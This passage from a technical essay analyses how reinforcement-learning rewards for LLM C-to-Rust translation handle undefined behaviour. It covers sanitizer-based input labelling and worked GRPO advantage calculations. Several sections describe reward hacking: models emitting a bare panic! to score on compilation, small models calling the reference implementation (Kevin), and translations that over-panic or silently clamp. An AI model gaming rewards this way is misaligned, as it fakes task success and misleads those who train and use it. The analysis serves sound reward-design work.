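Their comparison mixes two situations, running out of memory and requesting zero bytes. The `x` in the function's name is a GNU convention for a wrapper that ends the program when memory runs out, so callers don't check for failure, and a panic there is close to what the C does. For a request of zero bytes, the C equivalent is a null pointer, according to a comment in TranslationGym's code, but the next lines panic anyway. Returning a null pointer is also risky, because a caller that dereferences it through a raw pointer without checking brings back undefined behaviour. `Result` avoids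 both problems, but it changes the function's interface and therefore every caller.

### The purpose of the migration

People translate C to Rust mainly to get rid of memory errors, so a translation that keeps them has failed at its main task. Fromherz and Protzenko (2026) make this point in *Scylla* about translators that produce unsafe Rust, because unsafe code gives up the guarantees that were the reason for switching languages.

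Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program curl, doubts that the gain is so large. According to Stenberg (2026), in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, and a memory-safe language would most likely have prevented 14 of them, or 17.3%. That is far below Microsoft's 70%, and the smaller the gain, the more the risk of accidental changes weighs against it. Still, his figures bear mostly on whether to translate at all. Once a team has decided to translate, those 14 are the vulnerabilities that translation can remove, and a reward for reproducing them works against the reason for translating.

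### Faults without a stable result

Fidelity also assumes that the original program has one definite behaviour. The video encoder worked when a user compiled it without optimisation, but the same source ran forever when he compiled it with a development version of GCC 4.8 at a common optimisation level. Because a valid program never reads the seventeenth element, the compiler treated the loop counter as always below 16 and removed the test that ends the loop. According to a message on a Linaro mailing list, GCC's developers changed the final 4.8.0 release so that it would not break the program. The reference binary might therefore encode a video or hang, depending on which build of GCC 4.8 compiled it.

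Someone who favours fidelity can argue that most faults behave fairly consistently in practice. Signed overflow usually wraps, and `memcpy` copied in the same direction for years. This argument is fair for results that agree across compilers and settings, which a designer can check by building the C in several ways. Where the builds disagree, a translation that matches one of them reproduces behaviour that merely depends on the compiler or settings used.

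Reproducing a C fault can also require unsafe Rust, though many faults don't need it. *Humanity is stained by the sins of C*, on kirancodes.me, argues that a translation preserving all of C's semantics must be unsafe, and that the programmer intended a narrower computation than the code specifies. The first claim is too strong for many individual faults, since neither the Rust version of `mid` that returns 8 nor a wrapped sum needs an `unsafe` block. It does hold for reads and writes that reach unrelated memory, where the Rust would need a raw pointer and the same memory layout as the C. Even then, the result could change with the compiler, as it can in C.

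A model rewarded for reproducing faults may also reproduce them in programs whose owners want them fixed, while rewarding repairs might lead a model to "repair" defined behaviour, as the Debian maintainer did. Both are conjectures about training, but they are reasons to make the reward distinguish between kinds of fault.

### Translating first and fixing afterwards

One compromise is to translate the code faithfully, confirm that the translation matches the original, and then remove the faults in a second step. Each change is then small enough to review, and if something breaks, the team knows which step caused it.

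*From C to Idiomatic Rust* describes such a migration of iodine, a tool that carries internet traffic inside DNS queries, the requests computers send to look up website addresses. Vasily Sartakov, the paper's author, ran iodine's 12,500 lines of C through C2Rust and then had a coding agent rewrite the result one function at a time, starting with functions that call no others. Each rewritten function had to compile and meet rules for safe code. The program then had to carry real traffic for at least 30 seconds, complete a download and pass a test of its message format. Rewriting the 168 functions and replacing 37 unsafe global variables took 37 hours of a developer's time over four working days.

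| C-style construct | After C2Rust | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| C-style unsafe function declarations and types | 178 | 5 |
| Names exported for C code to call | 73 | 6 |
| Raw pointer arithmetic | 319 | 99 |
| Other low-level unsafe memory operations | 144 | 99 |

The interfaces ended up with almost no unsafe code, but 43% of the unsafe operations inside functions remained. Sartakov attributes these to the boundary with C, where the program needs raw pointers. However, some are in code that steps through DNS messages, which arrive from the network.

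The tests checked that the tunnel still worked, and they caught real mistakes, including two deadlocks that the compiler had accepted. But they used half a minute of normal traffic, which is unlikely to contain many malformed packets. In the simplified function that the paper prints, a name that runs past the end of its packet would make the safe Rust version panic, while the C would keep reading. The owner should decide whether one bad packet may stop the server, but the method has no step for asking them. A team that wants the second step to fix faults also has to change the expected answers, because a repair that alters the output will fail a test against the original.

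The larger risk is that the second step never happens. C2Rust's output still has all of the C original's memory errors, and the team has left behind its C tests and tools. Fromherz and Protzenko note that few tools exist for refactoring translated Rust, and that C2Rust dropped its own in 2022.

Users put little pressure on developers to clean up a faithful translation, since it works as well as the original. Ladybird (2026) enabled Kling's port by default on all platforms in the month it landed, while Kling was still putting off cleaning up its C++-like code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger port, that of Bun, a JavaScript runtime written in Zig, another low-level language. Vanek, in *Bun's million-line Rust rewrite is now mainline*, cites an analysis that counted about 13,000 `unsafe` blocks in the port when the project adopted it in May 2026. Willison (2026)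 reports that by June the port was running in Anthropic's Claude Code and barely anyone noticed.

A fault that the first step reproduces in safe code may be worse to inherit than one in an `unsafe` block. A sanitizer can report the bad read in the C version of `mid`, but in the Rust version that returns `r.limit`, the same fault is an ordinary branch that no memory checker would report. A team that translates faithfully first should record the known faults before the translation hides them.

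Fromherz and Protzenko propose reworking the C before translating it instead. Their tool, Scylla, translates a restricted form of C into safe Rust, so programmers first change the code to fit, testing each change with the project's existing tests and compilers. Through this work, the researchers also found and reported undefined behaviour in the compression program bzip2 and in Microsoft's implementation of FrodoKEM, an encryption method. The restrictions are considerable, since Scylla doesn't accept `goto` statements or several common pointer tricks, but fixing the C first removes the known faults from the reference binary.

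### Deciding by kind of fault

None of these arguments holds for every fault, and the defaults below take that into account. For example, callers can depend on a wrapped checksum for decades, but not sensibly on whatever bytes happen to follow an array.

| What the C does | Default for the Rust | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves oddly, but as C defines | Keep the behaviour and report it | The owner asks for a change |
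| Overflows, with a stable result | Keep the result, using wrapping arithmetic | The result becomes a size or an index |
| Reads outside an array but inside the same object | Return an error | The program treats the object as one flat array, or never uses the value |
| Reads or writes beyond the object | Return an error or panic | The program never uses the value it read |

The argument from authority is strongest when the C code's behaviour is defined. Code that cuts off long input may be wrong, but the C standard gives it only one meaning, and the Debian patch shows the risk of changing such behaviour in passing.

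For overflow, stable means that several compilers and optimisation levels give the same answer. Keeping a stable result does not reduce memory safety, and other software may have stored such results, for example as hash values in a file. Under this rule, the Rust version of `mid` keeps its negative average, with a note to the owner, who can correct it in one line. But if a wrapped value sets the size of a buffer, the buffer may be too small and the program may write past its end, so the Rust should report an error at the overflow.

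How to translate a read inside one object depends on the code. Some C programs deliberately run through a matrix as if it were a single row, and the Rust can do the same safely with a flat array. In `mid`, the value comes from `limit`, which is unrelated to the average, so an error is the better result. If the program discards the value, as the video encoder does, the Rust can leave out the read and still produce the same output, even if the read goes beyond the object.

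Other out-of-bounds accesses have no result worth preserving, and an out-of-bounds write can change any variable in the program. In a server, returning an error that the caller can handle is better than panicking, but either is better than continuing with corrupted data. Uninitialised reads should be fixed too, though Debian's case suggests that the fix should set the uninitialised bytes to a constant and leave the initialised ones unchanged.

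## Finding the test inputs on which the C program has no defined behaviour

A default for each kind of fault is useful only if the designer knows which test inputs trigger that fault. The designer can't tell this from the outputs, so the inputs have to be labelled before any reward is computed. The labels depend only on the C program and how the project builds it, so the designer can label the inputs once and reuse the labels for every translation the model writes.

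### The labelling procedure

Each input gets one of three labels: defined, fault-triggering or uncertain.

1. Build the reference binary with the project's real flags. Compiler defaults vary between Linux distributions, according to OpenSSF's *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++* (2025), so the project's own files may not list every flag. The command `cc -v` prints the full set.
2. Build the program again with sanitizers, keeping any flags that change what C code means. AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer can share a build, but MemorySanitizer needs its own.
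3. Build it a few more times without sanitizers, using a second compiler and both low and high optimisation.
4. Run every input on every build, more than once, and save the outputs, exit codes and sanitizer reports.
5. Label each input from this evidence.

| Evidence | Label |
|---|---|
| A sanitizer reports an operation that neither the standard nor the project's flags define | fault-triggering |
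| No reports, and every build gives the same output | defined |
| No reports, but the builds disagree | uncertain |
| A sanitizer build fails to run, or its report may be false | uncertain |

The expected answers should come only from the reference binary, because sanitizers change the memory layout and print reports among the program's error messages. When builds produce different output, the cause may be harmless, such as a timestamp, a printed memory address or an order of evaluation that C doesn't specify. Running one build several times exposes many of these differences. The undefined-behaviour labels could go in a field like TRACTOR's `has_ub`.

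Some sanitizer settings can cause test inputs to be mislabelled. AddressSanitizer exits with an error code at the first fault, but UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer normally prints a report and continues, so a script that checks only exit codes will miss the fault unless the program is compiled with `-fno-sanitize-recover`, which makes it exit. On Linux, AddressSanitizer also reports memory leaks by default, although leaks are not undefined behaviour. Clang's `-fsanitize=integer` group is unsuitable because it reports unsigned wrapping, which C defines, and so would flag many correct hash functions.

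Recording where in the run the fault occurred also helps, since refinement still requires the output before the fault to match. A sanitizer that stops the program can lose text the program has printed but not yet flushed, so the test build should turn off output buffering.

### What the tools detect in `mid`

AddressSanitizer detects out-of-bounds accesses to heap, stack and global variables, as well as uses after free. Programs typically take twice as long to run with it, according to LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*. Trail of Bits' *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024) describes its two main parts as redzones, which are guard areas between objects, and shadow memory, a separate region that records information about the program's memory, including which bytes the program may access. When the program accesses a redzone, it stops with a report.

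This design cannot catch the bad read in `mid`. The array `a` and the integer `limit` are fields of one object, so no redzone separates them, and the program is allowed to read `limit`. LLVM's list of limitations doesn't include this gap, but users have run into it. Pusl (2018), in *Known limitation or intra-object-overflow not working?*, wrote one element past the end of a ten-element array inside a structure and did the same to a separate array. AddressSanitizer reported only the write to the separate array.

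Pusl had even turned on an option that adds padding between fields. LLVM's *intra-object-overflow.cpp* tests that this option catches an overflow inside a C++ class, but the option had no effect on Pusl's plain C structure. Liew (2016), in *Buildling with/without AddressSanitizer causes divergent execution behaviour*, points out that padding also changes the size of objects, which breaks compatibility with code compiled without it, and that a bad index can jump over the padding.

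UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer inserts checks before operations that might be undefined, including signed arithmetic, shifts and uses of null or misaligned pointers. It also checks array indices if the compiler can determine the array's bound, according to LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer*. In `mid`, the declaration `int a[2]` supplies the bound, so the tool can report the read at index 2 when `i` is 1. It also reports the overflow when both elements are 2,000,000,000.

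If `mid` instead took a pointer, `int *a`, and a caller passed it `r.a`, neither sanitizer would report the read. The compiler would generally not know the array's bound inside the function, and the read would still stay within one object. Every ordinary build would probably return 8, so the procedure would label the input as defined and the reward would require the translation to return 8. This gap is serious because C functions routinely receive arrays as pointers.

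C programmers sometimes declare a short array at the end of a structure and allocate extra room behind it. GCC's version of the bounds check skips arrays that resemble this pattern, but GCC also has a stricter variant, `-fsanitize=bounds-strict`.

MemorySanitizer looks for uses of uninitialised values. It reports an error when, for example, a branch depends on such a value or a function returns one, so it would catch the function that never sets `sign` for an input of zero. It typically slows programs to a third of their normal speed. According to LLVM's *MemorySanitizer*, the tool may give false reports unless all the program's code, including its libraries, is instrumented. It can intercept the most common C library functions, but reports for programs that use other uninstrumented libraries should count as uncertain until someone has checked them.

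Valgrind needs no recompilation, which makes it useful for libraries without source code. Its main checker, Memcheck, finds out-of-bounds accesses and uses after free on the heap, as well as uses of uninitialised values, but according to Valgrind's manual, it does not check the bounds of stack or global arrays. Tom, a participant in a 2022 mailing-list discussion, explained that Valgrind can replace the memory allocator and put guards around heap blocks, but the compiler has already fixed the positions of all other variables. Valgrind can't report signed overflow either, because processors normally use the same instruction for signed and unsigned addition.

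| Tool | Overflow in `mid` | Read of `limit` in `mid` | Other important gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | missed | missed | uninitialised reads; bad accesses that land in another live object |
| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | reported | reported | arrays passed as pointers; use after free |
| MemorySanitizer | missed | missed | unreliable with uninstrumented libraries |
| Valgrind's Memcheck | missed | missed | bounds of stack and global arrays |

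### Faults that show up only between builds

Comparing builds can expose a fault that no sanitizer reports. In Liew's program, an out-of-bounds access probably reached the next field of the same object. AddressSanitizer didn't report it, but the program behaved differently with and without the tool.

Comparing a program's results at different optimisation levels is particularly good at exposing violations of C's strict aliasing rule, which says that, with a few exceptions, a program may not access an object through a pointer to a different type. enna1's *Strict Aliasing, TBAA and TypeSanitizer* gives a function that receives two pointers to the same floating-point number, one of them cast to a pointer to an unsigned integer. The function flips the number's sign through the integer pointer and then returns the number. If the number starts as 5, the function returns -5 when compiled without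 optimisation by either GCC or Clang. At `-O3` it returns 5 with both compilers, because the optimiser assumes that writing an integer cannot change a floating-point number.

LLVM has a detector for strict-aliasing violations, which *TypeSanitizer* describes as experimental. It can't share a build with the other sanitizers, it misses violations that an earlier optimisation has removed, and it can give wrong results for code that uses unions. A developer in the forum thread *Reviving TypeSanitizer* tried it on aliasing problems that users had reported after compilers broke their programs. It caught six and missed some others, though the developer had not yet checked whether those others were real violations. For now it is useful as an extra build, but a run with no reports is only weak evidence that the program has no aliasing violations.

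Agreement between builds is much weaker evidence than disagreement. Compilers tend to lay out a structure in the same way, so they can all return 8 from `mid`.

### Faults on ordinary inputs in bzip2 and FrodoKEM

Some faults occur on any input. Fromherz and Protzenko found several while preparing C code for Scylla. The FrodoKEM code converted byte pointers to pointers to wider integers, which C allows only if the address is suitably aligned, for example a multiple of four for a typical 32-bit integer. Rust checks this alignment in debug builds. The check failed, and the researchers traced the failure to the original C.

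FrodoKEM also copied 16-bit numbers four bytes at a time by converting their pointer to a 32-bit one, which is undefined as well. The researchers replaced these copies with `memcpy`, and the resulting Rust ran slightly faster than the original C. In bzip2, which dates from the mid-1990s and has a comprehensive test suite, they found one alignment fault and one aliasing violation.

Faults of this kind can make labelling useless. If a faulty copying loop runs on nearly every input, nearly every input is fault-triggering, and conditional equality requires almost nothing of the Rust. It is better to fix the C first, as Fromherz and Protzenko did, check that the outputs haven't changed and relabel the inputs. Their experience also suggests that a panic in the Rust can be evidence of a fault in the C, so if a safe translation panics on an input labelled defined, someone should check the label before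 concluding that the translation is wrong.

### Compiler flags that change the label

Some compiler flags define operations that the C standard leaves undefined. With `-fwrapv`, signed addition, subtraction and multiplication wrap. `-fno-strict-overflow` does the same and also makes pointer addition and subtraction wrap, according to GCC's *Options for Code Generation Conventions*. Under either flag, the label of the overflowing input to `mid` changes to defined. `-ftrapv` makes the C program stop when one of these signed operations overflows, so a Rust panic is the closest match. If a command contains both `-fwrapv` and `-ftrapv`, the later one takes effect.

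The Linux kernel shows why projects use these flags. OpenSSF reproduces a kernel function that adds a file offset to a length and returns an error if the sum is negative. An earlier line rejects negative offsets and lengths, so the sum can be negative only after an overflow. The compiler can remove this test during optimisation, just as it can remove the guard `x + 1 > x`. The kernel's developers build with `-fno-strict-overflow`, which keeps the test. The program's behaviour is therefore defined when this sum overflows, and a faithful translation has to return the same error.

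Clang's UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer inserts signed-overflow checks even under `-fwrapv`, so a labeller who trusts every report will mark defined inputs as faulty. Turning the check off would also hide division of the smallest integer by -1, which `-fwrapv` does not define. It is safer to leave the check on and ignore its reports about the three operations that wrap. Clang's current documentation also describes an attribute that makes a single type wrap or trap regardless of the global flags, so the labeller may have to check the source too.

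OpenSSF recommends several flags for production code that affect undefined behaviour, but not all of them make it defined.

| Flag | Effect | Label for an affected input |
|---|---|---|
| `-fno-strict-overflow` | Signed and pointer arithmetic wraps | defined |
| `-fno-strict-aliasing` | The compiler no longer assumes that pointers of different types refer to different objects | defined, if the access is also aligned and in bounds |
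| `-ftrivial-auto-var-init=zero` | The compiler fills uninitialised local variables with zeros | fault-triggering, with a more stable output |
| `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks` | The compiler keeps tests for null pointers that it might otherwise delete | fault-triggering if the program follows the null pointer |

The zero-filling flag is a borderline case. In the `sign` example, it would make the function return 0 for an input of 0, which is probably what the programmer wanted. But OpenSSF notes that the compiler still considers the variable uninitialised. That input should keep its fault-triggering label, with a note that the reference binary gives a stable and sensible result.

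### Inputs that break a function's precondition

A sanitizer can report an error caused by the test rather than by a fault in the program. For example, the function `sum(int *a, int n)` adds up the first n elements of an array. If a test passes an array of three elements and sets n to 10, the function reads past the end. The function can't check the array's length, so it has a precondition, a requirement that the caller pass an n no larger than that length. Every caller in the program may meet this precondition even though the test doesn't.

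Automatic test generators break preconditions easily because they often work on one function at a time. A language model that writes inputs for `sum`, as in TRAVEL, may set n without counting the elements. *RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) uses symbolic execution, which runs a function on unknowns instead of particular values and works out what it returns on each path. It fills every argument with unknowns and allocates memory for every pointer, following nested pointers up to ten levels deep. Unless a constraint links n to the size of the memory `a` points to, the analysis can include lengths that no caller would pass.

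RustAssure also replaces the results of external functions with unknown values. This lets Bai and Palit test a function even when the functions it calls don't compile in Rust. However, a helper that always returns a valid index in the real program can then return anything, so the function under test may read out of bounds. Bai and Palit acknowledge that memory errors in the C code can make a correct translation look different from the original.

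Tools that generate whole C programs can also produce undefined behaviour. In *TeTRIS*, Arafat and Nagy test rule-based translators on C programs made by altering operators, numbers and statements. The tool keeps types compatible and variables in scope, and it counts any difference in output as a likely translation error. Type and scope rules do not prevent signed overflow, so some differences could come from undefined behaviour in the generated C. Arafat and Nagy analysed the bugs by hand before reporting them, a check that a training reward lacks, and the translators' developers confirmed or fixed all 12.

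Whether an input breaks a precondition depends on what can reach the function. Calling `mid` with i = 1 exposes a real fault if `i` comes from a file without a check, but it is an invalid test if every caller passes 0. The safest approach is to run the whole program on files, arguments or network data and record what each function receives. For a library, the rules for what callers may pass have to come from the documentation. Tests that break a precondition should be removed or repaired, not counted as faults. Some will have no Rust equivalent anyway. For example, if a translation of `sum` takes a slice, the true length comes with it.

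Malformed data is different, because handling it is often the function's job. One of Bai and Palit's examples decodes text in UTF-8, the usual encoding for Unicode. Given the invalid byte sequence C2 41 (in hexadecimal), the C function returns -1 and stores the first byte, C2. A language model's translation stored 02, a value left over from partial decoding. The library's tests missed the mistake because they checked only the return value on invalid text. This input is unusual, but the C function's behaviour on it is defined, and a generator that filtered out all invalid text would discard it.

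### Reference interpreters and static analysers

A reference interpreter executes C source directly, following a precise definition of the language, and stops when that definition specifies no next step. It can track which object, and even which field, each pointer came from, so it could report the fault in the pointer version of `mid` that both sanitizers miss. It also examines the source before an optimiser can remove the fault.

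The result depends on which definition of C the interpreter follows. CompCert's reference interpreter, for example, would accept both faults in `mid`, because CompCert's version of C makes signed overflow wrap and treats a structure as a single block of memory. Interpreters are also far slower than compiled code, and they need a definition for every library function and compiler extension the program uses. They suit small functions and uncertain inputs better than large programs with thousands of tests.

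Static analysers examine a program without running it. Some try to cover every possible execution, and these can prove that a function has no undefined behaviour for any argument in a given range. Such a proof is stronger evidence than any number of sanitizer runs that report no errors. But to cover every execution the analyser has to approximate, so it also raises alarms about correct code. A designer can use a proof to label inputs as defined, but should treat an alarm only as a reason to look more closely. Large programs with many pointers tend to produce more alarms than people can review.

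Symbolic execution falls between testing and proof. It can cover many inputs at once, but the number of paths grows quickly with loops and branches. To limit this growth, RustAssure analyses each function separately, so it can raise false alarms over arguments that no caller would pass. It compares the C and Rust programs in a compiler's intermediate code, where differences between the languages can cause more false alarms.

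For a large training set, sanitizers and several builds are practical for most inputs. The slower tools are most useful for functions that receive arrays as pointers, because a run without a sanitizer report is the weakest evidence of defined behaviour there.

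## Scoring matches, panics and different outputs

Labelling the test inputs affects training only if the reward uses the labels. TRAVEL's reward has no such labels, and Luo and colleagues describe it precisely enough to calculate what a model trained with it would learn about `mid`. The same calculation works for rewards that leave out fault-triggering inputs or give credit for a panic.

### How TRAVEL scores a translation

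TRAVEL scores its five comparisons with the C program in one way while it searches for good translations and in another during reinforcement learning.

In the search, a language model writes a series of reasoning steps that lead to a translation. A finished translation earns +1 if all five outputs match and -1 if any differs. TRAVEL gives each step the average value of the translations that passed through it, and later rounds of the search favour steps with high averages. Luo and colleagues fine-tune their model on the high-quality results. They also train a separate scoring model, which takes the C code, the reasoning and the Rust as input and predicts the value the search assigned.

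In reinforcement learning, the model writes eight translations of each function, and each earns a reward r:

> r = 0.5 × r_exec + 0.5 × r_reason

The execution reward, r_exec, is the share of the five outputs that match. A translation that doesn't compile, or that matches on no input, gets -1 instead. The reasoning reward, r_reason, is the scoring model's prediction. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then turns the eight rewards into advantages:

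> advantage = (r − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training favours translations with a positive advantage.

The paper describes no sanitizer run or other check for undefined behaviour at either stage. Luo and colleagues keep only training samples whose C and Rust programs have both passed test cases, but a C program with a stable fault can pass. If those test cases are the five generated inputs, the filter also favours translations that reproduce the fault. Suppose one of the inputs to `mid` triggers the bad read. A Rust translation then passes only if it returns 8 for that input, so the training set will contain either a translation that reproduces the fault or no translation of `mid`.

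The reasoning reward is unlikely to correct this, because the scoring model learned from the search's all-or-nothing results. Luo and colleagues tested each half of the reward separately with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 515 contest-style programs.

| Training | Translations with correct output |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 68.35% |
| Plus reinforcement learning with the execution reward | 70.29% |
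| Plus reinforcement learning with the reasoning reward | 70.10% |
| Plus reinforcement learning with both | 71.07% |

Either half alone gives most of the gain, as expected if both carry much the same information. The evidence is weak, though, because the results of using one half and using both differ by only four or five programs.

### Four translations of `mid`

Suppose the five inputs to `mid` are three ordinary ones, the pair of 2,000,000,000s that overflows, and the call with i = 1 that reads `limit`. The tests run with overflow checks on. The table shows the scores of four translations based on execution reward alone. If the scoring model rates all four equally, adding its half of the reward doesn't change the formula's results, because the formula subtracts the group's mean and divides by its spread.

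| Translation | Overflowing input | Bad read | Execution reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safe code | panic | panic | 0.6 | -0.90 |
| 64-bit sum, safe indexing | 2000000000 | panic | 0.6 | -0.90 |
| Wrapping sum, safe indexing | match | panic | 0.8 | +0.30 |
| Wrapping sum, reads `limit` | match | match | 1.0 | +1.51 |

All four translations match on the ordinary inputs. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.166, so the translation that reads `limit` gets (1.0 − 0.75) / 0.166, or +1.51. A group of eight that contains each translation twice gives the same figures.

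The model therefore learns to avoid the two translations that never return a wrong number, and it learns most strongly to imitate the bad read. The scoring model would have to rate plain safe code 0.4 higher than the imitation to offset the difference in their execution rewards.

The search's all-or-nothing rule is harsher. Only the translation that reads `limit` gets +1, and the other three get -1, the same score they would get for returning nonsense. If GRPO used these scores as rewards, the advantages would be +1.73 for the translation that reads `limit` and -0.58 for each of the others.

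The build profile also matters. With overflow checks off, as in a default release build, plain safe code wraps and its reward rises to 0.8. That equals the group's mean, so its advantage is zero. The version with 64-bit sums keeps its reward of 0.6, now the lowest of the four, and its advantage is -1.41. Luo and colleagues give the compiler version, Rust 1.81.0, but not the build profile. On well-defined inputs, though, the profile seldom matters. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* reran 88 translation errors in the other profile, and 86 still differed from the C.

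A few faulty inputs can spoil a large share of the functions under an all-or-nothing rule. If a share p of the test inputs trigger faults independently, and a safe translation fails on each of them, the chance that it fails at least one of five tests is:

> 1 − (1 − p)⁵

| Share of inputs that trigger a fault | Chance that a correct, safe translation fails |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 41% |
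| 20% | 67% |

More thorough testing makes this worse. At p = 5%, testing twenty inputs per function would raise a safe translation's chance of failure from 23% to 64%. In practice faults probably cluster, since some functions have no reachable fault and others have several. If a quarter of the functions have faults on 20% of their inputs and the rest have none, the average is still 5%, but the 23% failure rate for safe translations drops to 17%.

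### Why one faulty input can dominate a group

Under GRPO, adding ordinary inputs often doesn't dilute the effect of a fault, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If seven of the eight translations panic on one faulty input out of five and the eighth reproduces the fault, the seven each receive a reward of 0.8 and the eighth receives 1.0. The eighth's advantage is +2.65. With one faulty input out of twenty, the rewards are 0.95 and 1.0, but the advantage is still +2.65 because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the gap between the rewards. Adding ordinary inputs reduces the fault's effect on the advantage only if the translations also differ on those inputs.

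*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises this division because it gives some questions more weight than others. Without the division, adding ordinary tests would help, because the imitation's advantage would fall from 0.175 with five inputs to 0.044 with twenty.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weight GRPO gives to improvement on a question with a pass-or-fail reward. If a share s of the answers pass, the weight is 1/√(s(1−s)), which is 2 when half pass and about 3 when one in eight does. Under an all-or-nothing rule, GRPO therefore gives more weight to improvement on a function where only a rare imitation passes than on one the model gets right half the time.

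*Kevin* (2025) describes a similar problem that arose when training models to write code for graphics processors. Small models often could not write working code and instead called the reference implementation they were supposed to replace. These cheats were probably the only answers with a positive reward, and the normalisation reinforced them disproportionately. The developers switched to a more capable model and gave zero reward to any answer that used the reference library's functions.

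No safe translation of `mid` can earn full reward under strict output matching unless it imitates the bad read, so a stronger model would not solve the problem. It may just be better at working out what the C program printed. In *Kevin*, by contrast, a good enough model could earn the reward honestly.

### Adding a reward for compiling

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*, use a different reward for their system, DepTrans. It adds a compilation score to a score for correctness:

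> R = 1 / (1 + number of compiler errors) + R_align

For functions with tests, R_align is the share of unit tests that the Rust translation passes. For code from larger projects that the system cannot run, R_align is CodeBLEU, which measures how closely the translation resembles a reference translation in wording and structure.

The compilation score does not help safe translations of `mid`. All four compile, so each gets an extra 1.0 and the advantages do not change.

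The source of the expected answers may matter more. Feng and colleagues take their functions from xCodeEval, a collection of programs with test cases. If a test's author worked out the expected answer independently of the C program, reproducing a bad read earns no reward unless the fault happens to give the right answer. The C program's output does sometimes differ from the expected answers. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations* found this in 7 of 100 programming problems used by another translator, AdaTrans, though undefined behaviour was not necessarily the cause.

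CodeBLEU doesn't depend on the C program's output. If an experienced Rust programmer wrote the reference with safe indexing, a safe translation will tend to resemble it more than an unsafe one will. But CodeBLEU doesn't test whether the code works. A translation with `i` in place of `i + 1` is wrong but nearly identical to the correct one.

Feng and colleagues also varied the balance between the two scores. They tested each version on 145 functions from two real projects.

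| Weights (compiling : correctness) | Compiles | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| 0 : 1 | 58.6% | 39.8% |
| 1 : 1 | 60.7% | 43.5% |
| 1 : 2 | 60.8% | 40.8% |

The equal weighting did best, but its lead over 1 : 2 is about four functions. In the first row, a model rewarded only for compiling learned to write trivial code, such as a bare `panic!`, which compiles almost anywhere and does nothing useful. Anyone designing a reward that gives credit for panics has to guard against this.

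### Leaving out the fault-triggering inputs

The simplest way to use the labels is to score only the defined inputs. For `mid`, that leaves the three ordinary ones, and all four translations earn 1.0. This stops the reward from favouring the imitation but doesn't make it favour safe code. *DAPO* (2025) points out that when every answer in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. It discards such groups and draws more prompts until the batch is full. So for `mid`, a model that already imitates bad reads will keep doing so.

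In a system like TRAVEL, differences in the reasoning reward may break the tie. When the execution rewards are equal, GRPO scales up any remaining differences. If the scoring model rates one translation in eight 0.02 above the rest, that translation gets the full advantage of +2.65. If the scoring model was trained on a search that included the faulty inputs, it may well give the higher score to a translation that imitates the C error. The designer therefore has to leave these inputs out of the search and the fine-tuning data as well as the final reward.

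This rule can also give full marks to silent changes, which Okhravi and colleagues rank worst. A translator might avoid panics by limiting the index to the last valid position, for example with `(i + 1).min(1)`. For i = 1, `mid` then averages the 6 with itself and returns 6. The programmer may have wanted that, but the caller can't tell that anything went wrong.

Leaving out inputs that trigger memory errors works only if the test for them is reliable. *ENCRUST* (2026), which presents another translation system, generates inputs for several C libraries with a fuzzer. It discards an input if the C program crashes or gives different outputs on two identical runs, and keeps 1,000 of the remaining inputs per library. This removes inputs that trigger faults with unpredictable results. But `mid` returns 8 on both runs, so the input that causes the bad read would pass the filter, and 8 would become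 the expected output. The rule also discards inputs that crash the C program, where a panic in the Rust would be easiest to defend.

### Giving credit for panics, errors and right answers

A reward can credit good responses to the fault-triggering inputs instead of ignoring those inputs. Suppose it gives credit for a panic, an error that the caller can handle, or the mathematically correct value, but none for the C program's faulty output. Plain safe code and the version with 64-bit sums then score 1.0, the wrapping version 0.8 and the imitation 0.6. The advantages are exactly the reverse of those under strict output matching.

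This version of the rule penalizes stable wrapped results too heavily, since they are usually worth keeping. If the reward also accepts the wrapped sum, it penalizes only the translation that imitates the bad read.

| Translation | Faulty inputs left out | Panic, error or right value credited | Stable wrapped result credited too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safe code | 1.0 (0) | 1.0 (+0.90) | 1.0 (+0.58) |
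| 64-bit sum, safe indexing | 1.0 (0) | 1.0 (+0.90) | 1.0 (+0.58) |
| Wrapping sum, safe indexing | 1.0 (0) | 0.8 (-0.30) | 1.0 (+0.58) |
| Wrapping sum, reads `limit` | 1.0 (0) | 0.6 (-1.51) | 0.8 (-1.73) |

The figures in brackets are advantages, again with overflow checks on.

Giving credit for panics encourages the shortcut that Feng and colleagues saw. A version of `mid` that consists only of `panic!()` fails to match C on any ordinary input but gets credit on both faulty ones, so it scores 0.4. On a function where four of the five inputs trigger faults, the same shortcut would score 0.8. Giving credit for panics only to translations that match on every defined input would prevent the shortcut from scoring. Any translation of a function with no defined inputs would meet that condition, so such functions should be left out of the training set.

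A less obvious form of the same shortcut is to panic too often. A translation of `mid` could panic on any element above a million. It would match the C program on ordinary inputs with small numbers and still earn credit for panicking on the input that overflows. To catch this, the tests need inputs that come close to overflowing but still have defined behavior in C. For example, 1,073,741,823 and 1,073,741,824 add up to 2,147,483,647, the largest value an `int` can hold, so `mid` must return 1,073,741,823 and a panic is an error.

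The scorer also has to give credit for a panic but not for a crash. A Rust program whose main thread panics normally exits with code 101, whereas the operating system kills a program that makes an invalid memory access through a raw pointer. Exit code 101 isn't enough to earn credit, because the program may have panicked for an unrelated reason before it reached the fault. The Rust output must therefore also include anything the C program prints before the fault. The panic message gives the source line, which can help a reviewer decide whether the right check failed.

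If the test program is written for a `mid` that returns a plain integer, a version that returns `Result` so the caller can handle errors won't compile with it, and TRAVEL's rule would give that version -1. The test program has to handle both return types and unwrap the value on success.

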